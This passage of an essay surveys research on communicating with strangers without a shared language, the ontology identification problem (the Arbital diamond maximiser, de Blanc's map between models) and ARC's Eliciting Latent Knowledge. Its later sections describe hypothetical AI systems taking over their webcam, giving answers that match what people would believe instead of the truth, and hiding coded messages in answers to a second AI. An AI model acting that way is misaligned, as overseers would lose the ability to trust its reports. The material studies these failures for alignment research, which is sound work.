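The method fails for problems outside PSPACE. Suppose Bob's longest message while working on such a problem is 1,000 bits. The problem has no interactive proof, so some deceiver could get him to accept a wrong answer. Imagine an Alice who copies the deceiver whenever a message is 1,000 bits or shorter, but correctly answers any question preceded by 1,001 zeros. She is helpful, because a program that added the zeros could get correct answers from her. Bob never sends a message that long, so he gets the wrong answer.

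Juba and Sudan used this construction to prove that, for problems outside PSPACE, every possible Bob fails with some helpful Alice. It follows that a Bob who is safe with all helpful strangers must also be safe with liars. The general problem of detecting computer viruses, one of their examples of what Bob might want help with, may well be outside PSPACE.

### Goals and sensing

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended the theory from questions like those about Hex to almost any goal. Bob becomes the user and Alice the server, and both interact with a third party, the world. A referee judges from what happens in the world whether the user has achieved the goal. If the server is a printer, for example, the referee looks at the paper. The server no longer has to be cleverer than the user, because it can help by having something the user lacks, such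 as a printer's ink.

The user usually can't consult the referee, so it needs sensing, a way to check from its own observations whether it is getting closer to its goal. A sensing test has to be safe, meaning that it eventually reports failure if the user keeps failing. It also has to be viable, meaning that it stops reporting failure when the user has the right strategy and server. Both properties are needed, because a test that always reports failure is safe and one that always reports success is viable, but neither tells the user whether it is making progress.

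Goldreich and colleagues give an example with two printers. One prints each bit as it receives it, and the other turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. Either is easy to use if the user knows which it is. A user who doesn't know and never sees the printed page has no strategy that works with both. But a user who learns that the first page came out wrong can flip every bit from then on. This is the same problem as the dictionary that swapped left and right, except that here the user can find out about the swap.

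Their main theorem is that sensing can make up for the lack of mutual understanding. Suppose that for each server in a class, some user strategy achieves the goal, with a sensing test that is viable for that server and safe for the whole class. Then one universal strategy achieves the goal with every server in the class. It uses one way of communicating until the test indicates failure, then tries the next. This makes the assumption about checkable goals mathematically precise.

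*Compatibility among Diversity*, Juba's survey of this work, illustrates sensing with a robot that moves goods around a warehouse. The user's camera may not show the delivery point, so the user can't always tell when a delivery has succeeded. That is acceptable if the user can find out, for example by removing whatever blocks the camera or getting another robot to report.

When the user must complete a task once and know that it is done, safe and viable sensing is both necessary and sufficient. For repeated tasks, it isn't always necessary. Suppose a traveller wants coffee every morning and doesn't mind what else comes with it. The traveller can order the first item on the menu on the first day, the first two on the second day, and so on. Once the order includes coffee, it will arrive every morning, even if the traveller can't tell it from tea.

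Juba and Sudan also suggested a goal for strangers of equal ability. Alice could send Bob a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check, and then send the solution. For example, she might send 8,633 and later its prime factors, 89 and 97, though a real puzzle would need far longer numbers. Even a one-way radio message could do this. The solution would look unpredictable until it arrived, when the receiver could see how it explained the earlier part of the message. Juba and Sudan thought this might be a sign of intelligence that doesn't depend on knowing English. It would help with Sonesson's worry that a receiver has no reason to suspect a message, although the receiver would still have to work out how Alice describes the puzzle.

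### The cost of a password

The universal strategy may take a very long time. Suppose Alice ignores every message that doesn't begin with a particular password of k bits. She still counts as helpful, because a program that contains the password can use her. Bob gets the same silence after every wrong guess, so each failure rules out one password and tells him nothing about the others. There are 2ᵏ possibilities:

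| Bits in the password | Possible passwords | Time to try them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 64 | 18 billion billion | 585,000 years |

If Alice chose the password at random, Bob's chance of finding it within m guesses is at most m/2ᵏ, so on average he needs about half the time shown. Juba and Sudan proved that no method avoids this exponential growth in time unless Bob could have solved the problem efficiently without Alice. With a star 50 light years away, trying every 10-bit password would take 102,400 years if Bob waited for a reply to each guess, so he would do better to send all 1,024 at once.

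Even if aliens don't use passwords, any arbitrary feature of their language that Bob has to get exactly right before Alice responds has the same effect. The theory of whale translation from Goldwasser and colleagues gave a more optimistic estimate of how much data a translator needs, because one message could rule out half the wrong translators at once, whereas a password rules them out one at a time. Goldreich and colleagues offer their solutions as proof that communication without a shared language is possible, but "do not recommend actually implementing" them.

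### Making the search shorter

Some passwords are easier to guess than others. A file sent to a PostScript printer should begin with "%!PS-Adobe", which is 80 bits long at eight bits per character. Trying all 80-bit strings would take far too long, but a user who has heard of PostScript would try this one early. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2010) therefore measures how far the two sides' expectations overlap.

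Suppose Bob thinks a typical stranger is equipped to deal with users of language A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. Alice's designer had in mind users of B with probability 0.6, C with 0.1 and D with 0.3. For each language, take the smaller of the two probabilities and add them up:

0 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4

Bob tries languages at random according to his own expectations. If Alice deals efficiently with the users her designer had in mind, the time Bob needs grows only as a fixed power of 1 divided by the overlap. Here the overlap is 0.4, so that number is 2.5. If Alice accepts only one random 40-bit password and Bob considers all of them equally likely, the overlap is about one in a trillion, and the saving disappears.

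This explains fairly well why a laptop copes with an unfamiliar memory stick. It is less helpful for aliens, because nobody knows how much their expectations would overlap with ours. Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, showed that it is hard to manage without some shared expectations. If no single set of expectations suits every possible stranger, and Bob can't tell the strangers apart until he makes progress, he can't succeed quickly with all of them.

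Better feedback can help far more. Juba and Vempala considered a stranger who sends 20 bits and expects 20 bits back. Each bit of the correct reply depends on whether a certain selection of the incoming bits contains an odd number of ones. If Bob learns only that a reply was wrong, he may make over 524,000 mistakes before he gets the rule right. If he also learns the position of one wrong bit each time, he makes at most 20 × 20 = 400 mistakes. Similarly, he could find a 40-bit password after at most 40 wrong guesses if Alice pointed out one wrong bit after each.

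Limiting how different the strangers can be also shortens the search. Juba's survey describes devices that could adapt by themselves when a network changes the format of its data packets. The new format must be a small modification of the old one, so a device only has to search through short "patches". Acknowledgements from the other end show that a packet arrived, and a short tag calculated from its contents shows whether the device has decoded it correctly. This is a promising approach to software updates, but the two ends already share a key for the tags and most of a language. Even so, Juba thought it was too early to expect acceptable performance from the methods in the survey.

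### Whether success is the same as shared meaning

Goldreich and colleagues take the meaning of a communication to be the goal it achieves, and find similar views in John Dewey, Bronisław Malinowski and Wittgenstein. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a builder calls "slab!" and an assistant brings a slab. On this view, if the assistant keeps bringing slabs when the builder calls for them, there is no further question about whether the two mean the same thing by the word.

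Juba and Sudan had been more cautious in 2007, writing that Bob's success "does not (and should not)" imply that he has learned Alice's language, only that he has learned to communicate with her in a functional sense. This caution is sensible. The colour-blind Bob ends up with excellent evidence that Alice can tell the balls apart, but he still doesn't know what red looks like, and she might even be telling them apart by smell. Similarly, an interpreter that gets correct answers about Hex may be useless for asking Alice anything else, whereas someone who shares a language can understand sentences about things that nobody has yet asked for.

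Juba would reply that there may be nothing more to find. The survey cites Quine's indeterminacy of translation as a reason not to look for the stranger's codebook, and says there are no known grounds for assuming that an exact mapping between symbols and meanings exists. But Quine's rival translations fit everything a speaker is disposed to say, while Bob's interpreter only has to work for one task. So someone who agrees with Quine can still think that Bob has missed much of what Alice's words mean.

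The theory does better with Kripke's problem about plus and quus. If Bob takes one of Alice's signs to mean plus and it really means quus, a check that works for large numbers will expose the mistake once the numbers reach 57. He can then look for another interpreter. He doesn't have to predict how Alice will use the sign next, as long as he can tolerate being wrong. In the version for repeated tasks, the user may fail any finite number of times, which is acceptable when the task is printing but not when one failure would be a disaster.

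A check can also miss part of what the user wants. Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, distinguish a "meta-goal", which concerns the world itself, from a "syntactic goal", which the user can verify from what it observes. Bob may want a printer that will print every document he ever sends, but he can observe only that the pages so far have come out correctly. Juba and Sudan suggest that we can express all reasonable goals of communication in a form we can verify, and so "that language is not a barrier to semantic communication". That seems too optimistic, unless we count only checkable goals as reasonable.

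Bob could check answers to more problems if he had a second stranger to question. *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (Babai, Fortnow and Lund) shows that a checker with two provers who can't communicate with each other can verify answers to a class of problems thought to be much larger than PSPACE. A detective who questions two suspects in separate rooms has a similar advantage. But Bob would need some assurance that the two strangers weren't in touch, and he would still need a question precise enough for the proof to apply.

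Suppose Alice's people visited Earth long ago, and Bob asks whether it rained on a particular day a million years ago where his house now stands. If no trace of that day's weather survives, he has nothing to check her answer against. Asking her twice will catch a careless liar, but not someone who is consistently wrong or whose word for rain also covers fog. Without a safe test, no strategy can guarantee him the right answer from every helpful stranger. He can still get a true answer from some of them, but to rely on Alice's answer he has to assume something about what kind of stranger she is.

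Bob might, for instance, learn her word for rain from today's weather and assume that she uses it the same way about the past. This is the same assumption about examples as before, and he could interpret the word correctly every day for the rest of his life without finding out whether the assumption holds for the past day he asked about. People who question a machine about things they can't check may have to make a similar assumption.

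## The diamond-making machine whose physics changes

Bob could only learn what Alice's words meant by dealing with her, whereas a programmer can write down a machine's goal in the machine's own terms before switching it on. But a machine that learns may later stop using those terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher in AI alignment, explored this in *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website he set up to explain the field. In his thought experiment, a machine with unlimited computing power has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

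Diamond is a convenient goal because it seems easy to define. A machine meant to make people happy would need a definition of happiness, whereas the amount of diamond is just the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This definition isn't perfect, because it also counts the central carbon atom in neopentane, a gas at room temperature. But that is only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms, compared with nearly all those in a diamond, so the machine would still do better to make diamond. Unlimited computing power simplifies the problem further, because a failure can't then be due to a slow computer.

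Ontology identification has to deal with two remaining difficulties. Physicists may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, and programmers who know what a diamond is may not know how to find one in the machine's model. The second difficulty is more pressing for today's neural networks, which form their own representations during training. Arbital also expects a machine to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

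### Attempts to write down the goal

The page starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be turning its actions into its observations and rewards, and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. If AIXI has a webcam, its programmers know that a program's output is a forecast of the webcam's signal, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. The best program may contain a model of every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that model.

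The programmers could ask AIXI to maximise pictures of diamonds instead, since they can recognise those in the output. AIXI would then do best by taking control of its webcam and showing it pictures of diamonds.

A second design, AIXI-atomic, considers only worlds made of indivisible atoms. Each atom in its model has a number for its type, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can now write a rule that counts every type-6 atom bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. This rule would work if the world were really made of indivisible atoms. But the machine will see the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics, and it can't consider the possibility that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation left to it is that a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It will therefore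 try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world that contains the computer, with unpredictable effects on our own world.

Letting the machine believe in quarks doesn't help if its goal still counts only indivisible carbon atoms. Suppose it is 99.9999 percent sure that atoms have parts. It assigns the same value to every world where they do, however much diamond that world contains. It will therefore give up a tonne of ordinary diamond for a one-in-a-million chance of one more indivisible carbon atom in the right place. Arbital points out that the machine behaves the same way whether it ignores a world because it considers it impossible or because nothing there matters to it.

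Writing the goal in terms of today's physics may not solve the problem, because people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and there may be something more fundamental. The programmers want the machine to notice that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, and to keep making diamond. Arbital calls this utility rebinding, but had no formula for it, even for a machine with unlimited computing power.

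One approach it suggests is to have the machine explain its observations in a language people can read, such as a network of causes and effects, in the hope that the best explanation will include a category for diamond. The programmers could then look for diamond by searching for units that each bond to four similar units in a tetrahedron, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. This could fail if the most natural explanation in that language is a network that simulates another program, because the diamonds would then be hidden inside that program.

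Another suggestion is to show the machine labelled pictures and tell it that diamonds are what causes the pictures. This is ostension again, with the usual problem that other things, such as a jeweller's lamp, also help to cause a picture of a diamond. Arbital also describes a stranger problem, credited to Paul Christiano. A very advanced machine might suspect that a distant superintelligence is simulating it, in which case the cause of the pictures would be whatever that superintelligence chose.

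The machine could also ask its programmers when it was unsure, which is sensible as long as it can find them. But a machine that represents programmers as things made of carbon atoms may no longer be able to identify them either.

### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc (2011) took a more mathematical approach in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagined an agent with a utility function U, which gives a value to every state in its old model of the world. The agent then adopts a better model with different states, so U no longer applies. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. His solution is a map, φ, from new states to old ones. Each new state gets the value of the old state it maps to, so the new utility function is U∘φ, meaning "apply φ, then U". The map can be probabilistic. If a new state maps to an old state with value 10 half the time and to one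 with value 0 otherwise, its value is 5.

To choose the map, de Blanc required that each model be able to simulate the other. An agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, work out what an action would do there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. Translating back requires a second map, written φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not exactly reverse the first.

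He measured the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true probability distribution P with an approximation Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × log₂(P(i) / Q(i))

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical. If P gives an outcome a probability of 1, the divergence is 1 bit when Q gives that outcome a probability of one half, and infinite when Q gives it a probability of zero.

Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be tables of where action x leads from each state in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be tables of what the agent's sensors show in each state. De Blanc looked for the pair of maps that minimises

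Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D adds up the divergences for all the states in a table. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the tables the wrong shape to multiply. This version follows his description in words.)

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small improvements. The first four columns of numbers show the best map from ten runs. The last two give the value of each new square for the original goal and for a goal of standing on old square 3.

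| New square | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Goal: right end | Goal: old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The other goal also translates reasonably, with the new middle square worth about half as much as the square to its right.

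The two models still don't match perfectly. In the new model, moving right from the middle square always leads to square 4. Translated into the old model, the middle square is old square 2 with probability 0.503. Moving right from there leads to old square 3, which the second map translates as new square 4 with probability 0.715. The route through the old model therefore gives the agent only a 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.36 probability of reaching square 4, a divergence of about 1.5 bits. The original goal survives because the ends of the corridor look different from everywhere else.

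The method doesn't determine which map to use when several fit equally well. Suppose a robot has to wait in the east room of two that look the same to its sensors, and it can only stay put or cross to the other room. Its new model also has two rooms, P and Q. Matching P with east and Q with west gives a mismatch of zero, and so does the reverse. The robot would go to P under the first map and to Q under the second. A map that divided each new room evenly between the old ones would avoid the choice, but it is ruled out because its mismatch is 8 bits. The room the robot prefers therefore depends on where the program's search happened to start.

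Naming the new rooms "east" and "west" wouldn't help, because de Blanc wanted the map to depend only on the structure of the models and not on their labels. A window in one room would break the tie. So would the robot's memory of which room it was in when the model changed, but de Blanc's formula doesn't use that memory. The problem is therefore fairly easy to fix, provided someone notices it. Lewis's swap between hidden pleasures and hidden horrors is harder to resolve, because everything the person sees and does fits both interpretations.

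De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. Even the map for the corridor has 20 entries, and one between models with 1,000 and 2,000 states would have two million. The method also matches states only by how they behave and look, and its formula doesn't include what the programmers cared about. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), varies the corridor to show how a goal can become unclear. An agent in a four-by-four grid can move only left and right, and its goal is to reach the right end. Then the top row gains a fifth square while the agent is in the second row. If "the right end" means the end of the agent's own row, nothing has changed, but if it means the rightmost square in the grid, the agent can't get there.

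### Ghosts and trees

De Blanc's agent changes its own model, but a machine that is supposed to help people has to translate from their models into its own, and theirs may contain things that don't exist. John Wentworth named this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), using the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. This person wants the ghosts to really be happy, so a reassuring report from the machine isn't enough. But if there are no ghosts, the machine can't make them happy either.

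Most of what people value has the same form. They care about trees, friends and strangers, which are all latent variables in their models of the world. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out whether this is so. A machine that learned from people's reactions to pictures of possible worlds could easily get this wrong. If it showed them one world with a hidden genocide, which they failed to notice, and another with mass graves on the news, it might conclude that people prefer genocides to be hidden.

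The machine can therefore use the human model, which may be badly wrong about the world, or a better one, in which the things people value may have no place. Wentworth didn't think this was always hopeless. "Tree" picks out a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice the pattern. This is the assumption of convergence, which is much more plausible for trees than for ghosts. Wentworth wanted a way to tell which concepts correspond to something in the world, and what they correspond to. He and Lorell later looked for conditions that guarantee a concept can be translated from one model to another.

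A reviewer of the post suggested building the translation in from the start. The agent begins with a deliberately incomplete model and a goal defined on it. It can then consider only new models that fill in the details of the old one, and each must come with an exact map back to it. The formula for the new goal is the same as de Blanc's, but the agent doesn't need to search for the map. But the original model can never change. If that model leaves too little open, the agent could end up like AIXI-atomic, forcing the evidence to fit a world of indivisible atoms.

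### Heat, carbon and mass

People have changed their physics several times without losing interest in diamonds. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that values should carry over in this way. Suppose people value warmth for its own sake, then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair that the universe contains no real warmth, or they could conclude that warmth is real and consists of this motion. Similarly, people didn't conclude after Copernicus that the Sun did not exist. Arbital's rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default value Y as we valued X.

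This is good advice, but it doesn't give a machine a procedure. Arbital accepts that an agent that stops caring about warmth is just as consistent as one that keeps caring, so consistency alone won't make a machine keep caring. The rule also works only if X turns out to be one thing. If people had valued the "heat" of chillies and the heat of fires as a single good, physics would have shown that they were two different things, and people would have had to decide how to value the heat of chillies.

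In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai doubts that people translate their values at all. He thinks we keep our old model, with its selves, other people and dumb matter, and use the new physics only for particular calculations. This lets us care about pain without deciding which movements of particles are painful. He doubts that this would work in a future where someone had a huge number of copies or had merged with a group mind. People's success with everyday objects is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because they may never have solved the diamond machine's problem.

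Dai's own example is a robot that collects loose change around the house. A prankster replaces its model of household objects with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal no longer applies to anything. A crash is fairly harmless, but Stuart Armstrong, whose classification Pärnpuu reproduces, rated the danger highest when the change adds a lot of noise to the machine's goal, because people would find that hard to detect.

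Pärnpuu compares the problem with changes of theory in science and concludes that it is several problems. Heat is the easy kind, because a law connects the old term to the new one. Pain is harder, because different physical states in different brains can all be pain, so no single law picks them out. He considers mass the hardest, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who held that Newton's concepts and Einstein's have no logical connection, even though both theories predict the motion of the planets well. A machine that has to increase the mass of a gold bar can succeed by throwing it faster if the machine identifies mass with what physicists used to call relativistic mass, which grows with speed. But at everyday speeds the old and new quantities are almost equal, so Feyerabend's view seems too pessimistic for a machine with everyday goals.

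Chemists' understanding of carbon has also changed. Weisberg, Needham and Hendry, in *Notes to Philosophy of Chemistry*, quote Mendeleev's 1869 remark that atomic weight belongs to carbon, rather than to coal or diamond, and was the only number then known for an element. Chemists later discovered isotopes, atoms of one element with different weights. Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, argues that atomic number, the number of protons, fixes what an element's name refers to. If so, carbon-14 is carbon, because it has six protons like ordinary carbon, even though it has two more neutrons. Scerri thinks what a term refers to matters more than how people define it, which is partly why he denies that the discovery of atomic number and isotopes was a scientific revolution of the kind Thomas Kuhn described.

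This supports the view that a concept can survive a change in its definition. But a machine that had kept the old definition would have behaved differently. Because about 1.1 percent of natural carbon is carbon-13, a machine that counted only carbon-12 atoms with four carbon-12 neighbours would leave out about 5 percent of the atoms in an ordinary diamond.

### Whether clear cases are enough

Arbital compares the question about carbon-14 to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Both questions arise when something that seemed indivisible turns out to have parts, and something else has most of those parts. Knowing all the facts about a chimpanzee's brain doesn't settle how much we should care about chimpanzees, so translating a goal into new terms may require a value judgement.

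A concept that picks out only the clear cases is reasonable for a machine meant to make some diamonds among other things. A jeweller, for example, can sell diamonds for a lifetime without deciding whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. It is less reasonable for a machine meant to make as many diamonds as possible. If that machine's definition includes some borderline material that takes half the resources to make, it will make only that material. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Alex Turner aims for the first kind of machine, and calls an agent that settles on maximising a single quantity "extremely hard and anti-natural". He proposes training an agent to value diamonds, which avoids having to write the right definition by hand, but the agent might learn to value glitter instead.

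A commenter on the Arbital page goes further and argues that the problem arises only because of the chosen example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the machine's model, which nobody would try with a real goal. A machine that had learned what a programmer is from experience could presumably learn it again after a change in physics. This is a fair objection to AIXI-atomic, but it is less convincing as a general answer because it assumes that the machine will extend what it has learned to the new case as people would.

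An automatic method for doing this might even have to assume what it is meant to find. Suppose people have correctly answered "Is the dog healthy?" in a finite number of easy cases, and the method learns from these to answer some harder ones. Every yes it gives is correct, and it can always give a yes in at least one new case. Its users add that case to the examples and run it again. If the method never gets stuck, it can stop only when it has dealt with every case, including ones that those people couldn't have understood.

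One such case might be an operation that turns a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. Doing the same to a diamond would make no difference. The method seems to need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds to treat the two cases differently, and it is hard to see how a few easy examples could provide it.

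This doesn't prove that such methods are impossible, because it relies on the strong assumption that the method never gets stuck. A method could instead answer "unclear" and stop. A machine choosing between operations could then pick an ordinary one without deciding whether the mirror-image dog was healthy. But it would still have to recognise that the mirror-image dog was an unclear case, and people who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't have thought to give it an example. The same difficulty arises in ELK, where a machine has to answer questions about things its trainers can't check.

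## The SmartVault: asking a machine what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in December 2021, describes a thought experiment about a machine that guards a diamond. The diamond is kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and devices that can stop a thief. The owners can watch the diamond through a camera, but the devices are too complicated for them to operate, so they train a machine to do it.

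The machine relies on a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a sequence of actions. The machine tries many sequences on the predictor and carries out the one whose forecast footage people would approve of most. This protects the diamond only if the diamond is safe whenever the footage looks good. Some sequences might let a thief swap the diamond for a glass copy, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would still look perfect.

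More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on always having more than the machine could fool. They wanted to ask the machine whether the diamond was still there. They argued that a predictor can't correctly forecast footage that shows a diamond after it has gone unless it somehow represents the trick, so it should contain the information. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

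### Two reporters with the same marks

The reporter is an added part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. The obvious way to train it is on scenes that people fully understand, hoping it will also answer correctly about scenes they don't. Christiano and colleagues tested this with a thought experiment in which people and the predictor both use Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Anyone who knows some of the values can use it to calculate probabilities for the rest.

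The human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor instead has a variable for every point in space, which records what is at that point. A direct translator goes through these points until it finds the diamond, then checks whether that point is inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and computes what a person who saw them would believe.

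Suppose the trainers use the first four scenes below and later ask about the fifth. The question is always "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| Scene | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The machine stops a thief at the door | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and leaves a crude drawing | A crude drawing | No | No |
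| A thief takes the diamond and leaves a perfect picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters get full marks in training, so their marks don't distinguish them, just as sums of numbers below 57 don't distinguish plus from quus. Training may even favour the human simulator, because if the trainers mislabel a scene, it copies their mistake and scores higher than the direct translator.

### How the predictor's concepts might differ

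The predictor's model may be more detailed than people's. People might think about solid objects while it represents only atoms, or about the particles of today's physics while it represents vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues thought this picture was useful but not very likely. The predictor might also use broader ideas that people lack. For example, it might forecast a society's future from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. A reporter would then have no obvious place in the model to find one person's wishes.

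They worried most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the predictor's workings are neither a more detailed version of human concepts nor a broader one, and may not contain anything people would recognise as a concept. They had language models in mind, because researchers could recognise some structures inside them but also found a lot they couldn't. If this got worse as models improved, it would become unclear whether a model was using words to express what it represented or only predicting what a person would write.

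### Harder training questions

One way to separate the two reporters is to train them on scenes that fool the people watching. A trusted operator could tamper with the camera and then label the footage, since the operator knows what happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get these scenes wrong. But if the operator used one of a hundred software weaknesses that an expert might think of, a reporter that simulates a viewer patient enough to check for all hundred would get the scenes right. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

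AI assistants could help people learn more physics, but people may still not be able to keep up with the predictor. It learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, and this may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than anything resembling science. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way.

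The most ambitious proposal was for people to adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the footage. But that model might use a different ontology, with no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could make excellent forecasts without being able to tell whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues compared this to aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe. We might eventually locate ourselves in the program, and the right correspondence with our concepts might then be obvious, but the researchers wanted to describe how anyone would recognise it.

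### Penalties for the human simulator

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* looks for penalties that would make the human simulator score worse than the direct translator even when both give the same answers. It treats the search as a game between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who looks for a predictor that would defeat it. One far-fetched predictor is enough for the breaker to win, because the method is meant to work whatever the network has learned.

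A penalty for complexity can favor a direct translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor becomes more detailed. Suppose, with invented figures, that describing human reasoning takes 10 million numbers, and that finding the diamond takes 1,000 in a predictor that represents solid objects. If the dictionary becomes a hundred times longer with each step from objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields, it reaches a billion numbers, and the penalty favors the human simulator.

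Penalising computing time has a similar weakness. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables, even looking up an answer may take a long time. The direct translator does save time by reusing what the predictor has already computed, whereas the human simulator must infer its answers from the footage. The counterexample therefore works only if human reasoning about the training scenes is fairly easy to imitate. Christiano and colleagues thought that a clever choice of scenes might still make this penalty work.

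The predictor produces the footage last, and the human simulator needs the footage, so trainers could also penalise a reporter for relying on variables the predictor computes late. This fails if a thief first fixes the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and only then decides whether to steal the real one. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out what will happen to the diamond, so the penalty would favour a reporter that answers according to what people will believe.

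Trainers could also penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specialised to its own predictor and outputs gibberish with the wrong one, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and outputting nonsense when attached to any other. This takes little memory if the predictor is easy to describe, as a vast simulation based on a few physical laws would be.

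The last penalty is for inconsistent answers. If two scenes are almost identical, but a corner of the thief's picture is visible in one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably a human simulator. The counterexample is a reporter that computes which answers would look consistent to people and gives those. Christiano and colleagues thought that this might take more computation than answering honestly, and considered their counterexample far from conclusive.

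### A prize for new ideas

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for better methods. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples that defeated the winners.

Several entrants started from two scenes that have identical footage, though the diamond is still there in only one. A human simulator must give the same answer for both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers vary even when the footage doesn't. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, a number that determines the outcome of a simulated dice roll. If a viewer would think there was a 10 percent chance of a theft, the reporter turns the predictor's state into a number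 from 1 to 10 and reports a theft when the number is 1. Its answers vary, but they have nothing to do with whether anyone took the diamond.

Random answers aren't much use, so other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's state. But the reporter could then send the second AI a code, hidden in its choice of words or, if the trainers allowed only yes and no, in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. Twenty such answers could distinguish about a million states.

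Sam Marks suggested penalising a reporter if its answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. In a series of thefts, for example, each thief might raise a screen in front of the camera twice as fast as the last, until one raises it between two frames. The direct translator's answers barely change, but the human simulator suddenly switches from reporting a theft to reporting none. However, it is difficult to measure how much the world has changed. If trainers measure it by the predictor's internal state, and that state is something like a list of sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change with a large effect on the meaning.

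Most of these counterexamples assume that the human simulator is simpler and faster than the direct translator. That may not be true of the networks people actually build, so the counterexamples show that the methods could fail, but not that they usually would.

Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding why it is hard. Christiano gave about a 50 percent chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. The contest helped more with understanding the difficulty than with finding a solution. ARC was pleased with the entries but noted that most explored approaches it had already considered. ELK was still an open problem in 2026.

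### Dictionaries that fit by accident

Even a guarantee that the reporter was a translator wouldn't be enough, because it might match human concepts to the wrong variables in the predictor. Suppose the predictor has a million variables that can each be on or off, and the trainers have labelled 20 scenes according to whether the diamond is present. A variable that has nothing to do with diamonds and is on half the time has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of matching all 20 labels. With a million variables, quite possibly one of them will match by chance.

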